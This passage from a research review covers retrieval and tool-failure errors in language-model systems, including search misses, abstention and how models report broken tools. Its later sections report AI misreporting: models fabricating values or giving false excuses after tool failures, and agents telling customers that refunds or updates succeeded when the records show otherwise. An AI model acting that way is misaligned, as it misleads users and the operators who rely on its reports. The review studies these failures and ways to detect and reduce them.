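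Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, without such readable meanings, but the problem is the same. The embedding model processes the amendment once, before anyone asks a question and without clause 14.2 in its input, so the resulting numbers can't record that this edit changes a notice period. Many systems add the keyword score to the embedding score, which helps when either method finds the passage, but here neither does.

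A better remedy is to describe the passage when storing it, for example as "shortens the notice period in the 2021 contract". *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) tested this idea on the related problem of finding the right software tool in a large registry. In a registry that held only the names of 1,000 tools, recall at 15 rose from 13.4% to 46.7% after a language model wrote a fuller profile for each tool. On registries that already had good descriptions, the profiles made no difference or did slight harm.

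### What a fixed number of dimensions rules out

Some misses may be unavoidable for embeddings, however good the model. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit that depends only on the length of the list, its number of dimensions d. Take a collection of n documents, and suppose that for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that ranks exactly those k on top. Suppose also that each of the k has to outscore every other document by a gap of at least 2γ, where all lists have length 1 in the geometric sense. Then

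C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

Two different sets need two different queries, and each query must retrieve a document that the other must exclude. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ centred on the queries do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball holds at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones, which proves the bound.

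With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the bound requires 12 dimensions if each query has two relevant documents, 425 if each has 100, and 3,296 if each has 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The theorem therefore matters only for queries with hundreds of relevant documents, and only if users might ask for any combination of documents. It rules out almost nothing for a question about one clause and one amendment, which needs only two documents.

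The bound is also far below what is needed in practice. Weller and colleagues removed the language model and had an optimiser adjust the numbers in the embeddings directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating from their small experiments, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could cover all pairs from about 4 million documents. A real embedding model would do worse because it has to derive the numbers from the text.

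LIMIT tests embedding models on real text with a task that looks trivial. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes X?", each with two relevant documents. The relevant documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover almost every possible pair among them. The best embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall in their top 100 results. When the collection contained only the 46 documents, no model found both relevant documents for every query even in its top 20 results, which is nearly half the collection.

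The theorem can't fully explain these scores. In the free optimisation, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models that failed have between 1,024 and 4,096. Shortening their embeddings did lower the scores, so dimension matters. But most of the failure on the small version must come from how embedding models learn to place text. Training on similar examples barely helped, raising one model's recall at 10 from near zero to 2.8%.

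Other methods did better on LIMIT. BM25 scored almost perfectly because the thing a person likes appears word for word in the query. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, and a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. GTE-ModernColBERT, which stores several embeddings per document instead of one, scored well above the ordinary embedding models but did not solve the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 46 documents together with the 1,000 queries and got every one right. But a language model can't process a whole company archive for each question, so a less computationally demanding method has to select the documents it receives.

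If the search leaves out the right tool, later steps can't select it. In Sorathiya and colleagues' largest registry, with 7,278 tools, recall at 15 was 54.9% for BM25 and 62.5% for the best embedding model. A small language model then ranked the 15 candidates and usually put the right tool first when it was among them. Replacing the small model with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of correct first choices by only 3 percentage points.

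### How many errors start with the search?

Estimates of the share of errors that come from the search run from about a third to more than two thirds. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) examined 200 errors made by its own system, which searches in several rounds. The errors came equally from four sets of questions, and the paper attributed 32.5% of them to the search. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a web search and 621 research tasks, of which it solved 38.2%. The paper classed 39.6% of the model's failures as a "Retrieval Miss".

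*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in daily use on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions covered each day's BBC News reports in six languages, so the chatbots had to search. Their accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Search failures accounted for 71.5% of the 1,497 errors that the researchers classified, the highest figure for question answering.

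These studies count different things under similar names.

| Study | Search's share | What counts as a search error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aghajani Asl and colleagues | 32.5% of errors | The search did not bring up a critical document, most often because the collection did not have it |
| Du and colleagues | 39.6% of failures | The agent overlooked information that was already in the tool or knowledge base |
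| Sorathiya and colleagues | 68% of misses in the largest registry | The right tool was not among the top 15 |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 71.5% of errors | The search found nothing relevant (38.8%), or a related source with different details (32.7%) |

In Aghajani Asl and colleagues' most common case, the collection lacked the information, so no retriever could have found it. Du and colleagues' category covers nearly the opposite case, in which the system missed information it could have reached. The two percentages measure different failures and are not directly comparable.

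The share also depends on the task. On TriviaQA, a set of obscure single-fact questions, the search caused 47% of the errors in Aghajani Asl and colleagues' sample. On questions that combine facts from several documents, many more errors came from the step that judges whether the evidence is complete. The labels are uncertain too. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify each error. All three agreed on 54.5% of the errors. For 141 errors, no two agreed, so a fixed order of priority determined the label.

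The share of errors caused by the search also depends on how well the model reads, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean the search is bad. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 40 of them because of the search. If a better model halves the other 60 and the search stays the same, the search causes 40 of 70 errors, or 57%. The search's share should therefore rise as models get better at reading.

The model can be part of the search. Suzgun and colleagues point out that it writes the queries and picks among the sources. Du and colleagues found that agents answering map questions most often went wrong in the opening broad search. The agents combined too many keywords or used ones that were too general, and the right place never made it onto the list of candidates. A more capable model might avoid such errors without any change to the search engine.

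### Near misses in the news

The near misses in Suzgun and colleagues' data don't look like failures. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English-language sources that put the figure at 10 to 12%. Their answers matched those sources but were wrong for the BBC report. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong".

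All six chatbots did worst on the Hindi questions, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other languages. They cited the English Wikipedia more than any other source for Hindi questions. Every query came from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the results towards English pages, and the Hindi service covers more local news, which is harder to find in any language. Neither factor seems to explain the whole gap, since accuracy on education stories, for instance, was also lower in Hindi than in the other languages.

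Model size predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 beat the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini by 16 points, but Google's lighter Gemini 3 Flash finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, which may have given it a small advantage. The multiple-choice format inflates all the models' scores. When one day's questions were asked in both formats, accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and about 71% without.

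Knowing how often a chatbot cites web pages doesn't help users catch such errors. GPT-5 cited a web page in 97.8% of its replies and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. The data show no clear link between citing and accuracy, though six chatbots are too few to rule one out. Following the link may not help either. A reader who checks the source behind the claim about Indian sailors will find the figure of 10 to 12% there, as the chatbot reported.

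A missing citation to the original report doesn't mean the answer is wrong, either. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, though every question came from a BBC article, and it still answered 90.4% correctly from other sources. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, so chatbots that respect its rules have to look elsewhere.

### When the passages can't answer the question

Once the passages are in the input, it matters whether they contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. If someone asks which country Ali lives in and the passage says only "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient.

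The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true, so it can be used in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet. But the context also counts as sufficient when the contract search finds clause 14.2 and misses the amendment, even though it then supports the wrong answer, "ninety".

Joren and colleagues hand-labelled 115 difficult questions and recorded how five models from 2024 responded to them. The table gives the number of questions, calculated from their reported percentages.

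| | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 29 | 18 |

Every model abstained on at least half of the questions it had no basis for answering, but made up answers to some of the others. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash come closest to a size comparison within one family, though Google has published neither model's size. Pro answered more questions correctly (58 against 53) but also gave more wrong answers (30 against 21), because it guessed where Flash abstained. If abstentions count as failures, Pro failed less often than Flash, but 53% of its failures were silent, meaning wrong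 answers rather than abstentions, compared with 34% of Flash's. This comparison uses a small sample and old models.

Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would have discarded many right answers on three larger sets of questions. Models correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, partly because they had already learned the answers and partly because yes-or-no questions are easy to guess.

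Training a model to say "I don't know" didn't work well either. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after replacing the answers with "I don't know" in a fifth of the training examples, all of which had insufficient context. On one dataset of questions that need several facts, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, apparently because the other four fifths of the examples had trained it to answer.

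### Missing passages and misleading ones

A more recent experiment with newer small models separates two situations that the word "insufficient" can cover. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" set, all five passages were on topic but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" set, one of the five had originally contained the right answer, but Setiawan replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same kind. For example, the passage for the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Setiawan instructed the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

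The table shows how often each model answered anyway. Natural Questions contains real search queries, mostly about single facts, and HotpotQA contains questions that need two passages to answer.

| Model | Natural Questions: missing | Misleading | HotpotQA: missing | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
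| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |

When the answer was missing, these small models abstained almost every time, much more often than the larger models of 2024 did. The comparison is unfair to the older models, because Setiawan's output format requires the model to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". Even without the instruction to abstain, the models answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions (26.7%). Offering abstention as a regular option may increase it as much as telling a model when to abstain.

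When given a misleading passage, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% gave the right one. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the average share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

Setiawan describes this as a collapse of abstention, which seems too harsh. The prompt asked whether the passages contained enough information, and they did, including by Joren and colleagues' definition. One passage answered the question and the other four didn't address it. A careful human reader who didn't know the singer would have written "Anne Archer" too. The models' own knowledge was little help, since they got only 12.0% of these questions right without any passages. The experiment does show that an instruction to abstain protects against an empty search but hardly at all against a plausible wrong result.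 In HotpotQA, the planted name often broke the link between the two facts, which may be why the models accepted it less often there.

Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, looks safest in the table, but it answered fewer questions in general, even when all five passages were good. After Setiawan corrected for this, all three models failed on roughly half of the misleading cases.

When the question contains a false detail, a search tends to make things worse. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 news questions, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation, and added the option "insufficient information to answer", which was now correct. Four chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers suggest that the chatbots take the user's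 version of events as given and look for material that fits. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but still chose the correct option only 46% of the time.

### Size, reasoning and the decision to abstain

Larger models had little advantage in the broadest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 20 models on 20 datasets, with questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise or depend on outdated information. It also found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The loss appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

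A plausible explanation is that such training rewards a model for answering and rarely for declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, developers would have to train models to act on a distinction they already make.

These results don't settle how size affects abstention after a failed search. Most unanswerable questions in such tests are themselves flawed, but a failed search leaves the model with a sound question and inadequate passages. Evidence from within single model families is mixed. Among Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed more than Flash when the passages were insufficient, but the larger Gemma 3 model in Pęzik and colleagues' test declined far more questions about recent events than the smaller one.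 How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty probably matters more than the number of parameters. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models trained since then may behave differently.

### Giving up when the evidence is there

A model can also conclude that no document contains the answer when one does. An example is Du and colleagues' "Retrieval Miss", in which GPT-5 overlooked available information and often reported that it could not determine the answer. In the same set of failures, 28.2% were guesses or invented details that went beyond the evidence. The same model, using the same search tool, therefore often made both errors. Making it more cautious overall would reduce the guesses but increase the false "cannot determine" replies.

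In Setiawan's experiment, instructing models to abstain also removed correct answers. When all five passages were good, the instruction lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that disappeared, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% had been right. A stricter check had the model answer a second time without any passages, and abstain if it was fairly confident of a different answer. This cut the answers based on misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the answers that the models had got right from good passages, a much larger loss than the instruction caused.

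When a system abstains, the user can see that it has no answer and look elsewhere. A system does more harm when it fails to find something and says that the thing doesn't exist. In the contract example, it could truthfully say "I found no amendment," but "the contract has no amendments" is a false claim that a user could reasonably act on. The system that told Leung and colleagues a company had raised nothing made this mistake.

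In an agent, the same misjudgment can go unseen, because the agent decides after each search whether it has enough evidence. Aghajani Asl and colleagues tested the component of their system that makes this decision. It was right 72 to 83% of the time on questions that combine several facts, but only 54% of the time on TriviaQA's single-fact questions. The system answers too early if this component wrongly judges the evidence complete, and keeps searching and adding loosely related passages to the input if it wrongly judges that something is missing. On the multi-fact questions, answers were best after two or three rounds of searching and got worse with a fourth. On TriviaQA, where the first search had usually found what was needed, every additional round made the answers worse on average.

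## What does a model report when a tool fails?

A document search that misses the evidence still returns passages for the model to read, but a failed tool call may return only an error code, an empty field or half a table. The model still has to respond to the user.

Suppose the tool responds to the earlier request for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K with the status "ok" but has "[REDACTED]" where the balance should be. As with the unreadable balance, the model's reply can be an honest report, a false excuse ("I'm not able to look up account balances"), a hedged value or a fabrication. A fabrication here is either an invented figure or "[REDACTED]" given as the balance without a warning. Sethi and colleagues count false excuses and fabrications as dishonest, because a false excuse misstates why the balance is missing and a fabrication misstates the balance. "Dishonest" describes the reply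 and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

The "[REDACTED]" response is an unsignalled failure, because its status indicates success and the model has to infer the problem from the content. It would have been a signalled failure if the tool had returned the status "error".

### Broken calculators and missing tools

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which might return 205 when the answer was 25. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. When the models reasoned before answering, a warning that the tool can give incorrect answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and that of Command-R+, a model from Cohere, from 60% to 84%.

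A wrong account balance is harder for a model to detect than a wrong sum, because the model can't recompute the balance itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this harder case by altering values that tools returned during longer tasks such as travel booking and share trading, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%. Six models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and an altered value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often the models detected altered values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing. An instruction to check each tool result made no difference in the one pair of models that received it.

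In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary tool in 575 tasks and asked each model whether it had the right tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised that a tool was missing in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 6%. Meta's Llama models did not improve steadily with size. The 8B model recognised the problem in 2% of cases, the 70B model in 36% and the 405B model in 2%. Yet the 405B model solved 24% of these tasks, while the 8B model solved 11% and the 70B model 7%. Recognising that a tool is missing and working around its absence seem to be separate skills.

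### When the status says "ok"

Sethi and colleagues' benchmark has 1,024 items, spread evenly over eight failure types and 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank, a warehouse and a hospital laboratory. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable payload, so retrying can't help. The main model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "deployment" prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, which a neutral prompt omits.

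| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies, neutral prompt | Dishonest replies, deployment prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unsignalled (status "ok")** | | |
| Redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
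| **Signalled (status "error")** | | |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

These rates cover 688 items, 86 for each failure type. They exclude the other 336 items, in which the question asked for something outside the tool's described purpose, so a model that declined for that reason was telling the truth. Under the deployment prompt, 97 of the 688 replies (14.10%) were dishonest. All 97 came after unsignalled failures, and only one was a false excuse.

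The 45.3% for redacted values is less alarming than it looks, because "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication. A person can see that the balance is hidden, though a program that processes the reply might not. The published rates don't separate repeated placeholders from invented figures, so they don't show how many users would have received a made-up balance. The model is most likely to repeat obvious junk when values are redacted or corrupted, but the rate for the other four unsignalled types is still 11%. Of these four, outdated values are probably the most harmful, because last month's balance looks just like a current one.

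*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports a much higher fabrication rate, 56.6% across four models, but defines fabrication even more broadly. When a tool returned nothing usable, Singh counted "there is no profile data available for user ID usr_4821" as a fabrication. If the tool returned an empty list, that answer is a natural interpretation, because a working database also returns an empty list when nothing matches. The 56.6% therefore seems to reflect mainly how often models take an empty result to mean that no matching data exists.

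Taking a tool's results at face value can mislead users. In Li and colleagues' tests of live commercial services, 94 runs ended with no records because the service did not recognize the model's search term. In 41% of these runs the model reported that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". The model tried another term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts found records.

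An ignored filter is harder to notice than an empty result. One people-search service expects company sizes in the form "51,200". When the researchers wrote "51-200", it returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter. The correct form returned 28,417. A model would not be able to tell from the longer list that most of the companies were the wrong size. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach these services, although the results reflect poorly on its suppliers.

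False excuses were rare in both Sethi's and Singh's main experiments, but the prompt can encourage them. When Singh added a sentence telling the models to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, false excuses rose from 1 of 396 replies to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, where a model might claim that privacy rules prevented access when the tool had returned nothing. An operator who reads such a reply would think a safeguard had worked, and might not look for the broken tool.

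### Smaller models and explicit errors

In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models fabricated more overall, and the instruction to rely on the tool's value increased their fabrication more. It raised fabrication by 5.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.5 in the lighter Flash-Lite, and by 6.2 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

Singh's results agree only partly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fabricated at almost the same rate (55.0% and 53.8%). Llama 3.1 8B fabricated more often than Llama 3.3 70B (74.6% against 50.0%), but only 63 of the 8B model's 120 runs produced a usable reply, and the two models come from different releases.

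The 0% for signalled failures doesn't hold for every model either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test with broken browsing tools in which 61% of replies from the older o3 model were deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. During GPT-5's training, OpenAI had disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. The two models differ in other ways too, but the drop suggests that honest reporting depends a good deal on training.

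### When only part of the data arrives

Sethi and colleagues left the model no other way to find the value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test in which agents can often recover from the failure. Agents work with real files and databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks has an alternative route to the answer, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across tasks. The nine fault types include timeouts, locked databases, denied permissions and truncated results. Some faults clear up on about half of retries, and others never do.

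The researchers compared each final answer with the known correct answer. They counted a wrong or unsupported value as fabricated, and a reply that gave no result or said the data were unavailable as an honest failure. Each model had 525 runs with a fault, for a total of 2,100 across all models.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
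| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

The larger Llama model recovered more often than the smaller one and fabricated less often. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so about half of its failures were silent. The fabrication rates include mistakes that an agent would have made even with working tools. In 118 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

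Explicit errors also led to some fabrication here. After a denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact and 78.1% in an honest failure. Unlike Sethi and colleagues' models, these agents could continue after an error, search other files and build an answer from what they found. This probably explains much of the difference.

Truncated data caused fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault, and was the worst fault for every model. In one task, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table with no sign that any were missing. The agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word here because the agent correctly added the rows it had, but the user still receives a wrong total with no warning.

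In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, truncation was the least harmful unsignalled failure, at 3.5%. The response broke off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. A model given half a sales table, however, can still compute a total. The danger of a truncated response seems to depend on whether the remaining part can pass for a complete answer.

Kaynar and colleagues tested this directly by changing only the payload, while the task and the faulty call stayed the same.

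| Payload | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated data | 42.0% | 22.8% | 35.2% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| Message that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

When the tool returned an explicit refusal instead of truncated data, fabrication fell by more than half and the share of correct answers rose by 18.5 percentage points. An agent that is told there is no data can look for another source, and one was usually available here. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with truncated data and in none with the refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 37% and 33% of runs, so failure to detect missing data explains little of its fabrication.

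Kaynar and colleagues found a pattern they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data at once and builds on it, rather than fabricating after many failed attempts. When a tool returned truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. More retries might not have helped, because the tool would have returned the same bad data again.

The researchers conclude that fabrication depends more on the type of fault than on the model. In their data, fault type explains 6.1% of the variation and the choice of model explains 3.8%. That ranking holds for these four models, but neither factor alone predicts much about a single run.

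Real tools also return incomplete data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools for searching scientific databases, found missing data or fields in 38 cases, more than any other problem. The audit collected examples of failures and did not measure how common they are.

### Does reasoning help a model notice?

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% after truncated data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. A plausible explanation is that writing a sentence about a result gives the model a chance to note that the result looks incomplete.

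Kraishan's results seem to contradict this, since reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same developer. But the two experiments compare different things. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training. The reasoning models also changed their plan after a fault 10.4 percentage points more often, so they may have noticed some problems and acted on them without mentioning them. Kraishan's measure of noticing could miss these cases because it relies on what the agent says next. Either way, the user hears less about what went wrong, and the reasoning models did not recover more often.

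### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented details

A model's reply can be unfaithful to a tool's output even when the tool works correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model has probably memorised, such as an unexpected share price. The scoring separates three errors: not calling the tool, calling it but leaving the returned value out of the answer, and adding details that the tool did not return. The other 250 tasks need no tool, so any call counts as needless.

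| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Needless calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
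| Grok-4.3 (best overall) | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In both families, larger models ignored tool results less often. Skipped calls did not follow this trend. The 70B Llama model skipped slightly more calls than the 8B one, and Qwen2.5-72B skipped more than Qwen2.5-32B. Needless calls depended more on family than on size, with the Llama models making them on most tasks and the Qwen models almost never. Soni counts a needless call as an error even if the answer is right, so such an error may only waste time.

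On tasks that need a tool, skipping the call is the most common error for every model here except Llama-3.1-8B, and a user may not be able to tell when this happens. GLM-4-9B, which Soni left out of the ranking, never made a valid call on these tasks, but in several answers it cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Only the call log shows that no tool was involved.

Models rarely invent details in this test, probably because the tool always returns a clean, usable value. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models by disturbing different stages of tool use, including the tool descriptions, the user's request and the tool's output. Disturbing the output caused the most problems.

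A model scores well on ToolFailBench by accepting surprising values and on the broken-calculator test by rejecting them. A model that accepted every tool output would do very well on the first and fail the second. The right response depends on whether the model can check the value. It can recompute a product, but it can't check an unexpected share price from memory, because the price may well have changed since training. Documents that contradict what a model learned in training pose the same problem, because no fixed level of trust is right for every source.

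### Claiming that the job is done

Agents also change records, issue refunds and cancel bookings, and they may report success when the system's records show otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families, 1,730 of which failed. The agent reported success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones. The rate varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

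The false-success label is somewhat broader than the airline example suggests. It depends on the wording of the agent's last message and on whether the final database state matches the expected one. An agent that cancels the wrong booking and truthfully says "I've cancelled the booking" could therefore count as a false success. The customer would still be misinformed, but the agent would have made a mistake about the task rather than claimed an action that never happened.

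In a second set of tasks, agents operated apps and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database themselves, so the label didn't depend on wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents had recorded "success" in 75.8%. This rate excludes agent designs that always record success when they finish. The models were also older and included GPT-4o.

In telecom support, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer could check the result independently, for instance on a phone, which may have prevented false claims. But telecom was the only setting in the study where the customer could do this, and it had just 15 cases, so other features of telecom tasks may be responsible.

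Language models were poor at spotting false success in another model's conversations. Advani measured how often a detector ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Five models with various prompts scored at most 0.64, partly because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83. Reviewing only the most suspicious 10% of conversations would find 72% of false successes with the classifier's ranking and 13% with the best language model's. However, half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, and a version trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa. Checking an agent's claim against the database, where possible, is a better test than analyzing its wording.

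### Ways to get more honest reports

The most direct fix is to make tools report their failures. Li and colleagues sent deliberately malformed requests to services from 27 vendors. The caller got an error in all 111 cases where the tool's machine-readable description contained the rule that the request broke, but the request failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule appeared only in text written for people. Most of the errors came from an automatic check before the request reached the vendor, so a developer can add this protection without changing the service. Kaynar and colleagues' payload experiment suggests the benefit would be large, since agents recovered more often after an explicit refusal than after truncated data. However, a tool can only report problems it detects, and the software that passes on a truncated table may not detect that data is missing.

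Changing the prompt can also reduce dishonest replies. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. The rate fell less, to 4.51%, when they replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output, and to 6.54% when they kept the original instruction and added one to verify.

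The researchers attribute the difference to giving the model an explicit alternative to answering. That fits Setiawan's abstention experiment, where there were very few answers without evidence when the format included "abstain" as a regular option. But the prompt also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, and these are largely the failures in the benchmark. The researchers held back some domains for the final test but no failure types, so the line may work less well on problems it doesn't name, such as a table with half its rows missing.

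Every payload in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the line makes a model reject a good value, which a developer would need to know before adopting it. Setiawan's strictest check, for comparison, withheld half of the right answers.

The line also helped with the prompts of existing software for building agents. Sethi and colleagues audited nine such frameworks and found none whose prompt specifies what the model should do when a tool fails. On the held-back domains, adding the line reduced dishonest replies from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents. Software can also check the line and alert an operator when it contains "FAILED". A missing line is also a warning, because nearly half of the replies in which the model left it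 out were fabrications.

A general instruction to be honest helped less. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. It fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but stayed about the same when data was truncated (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). An agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing has no reason to apply the instruction.

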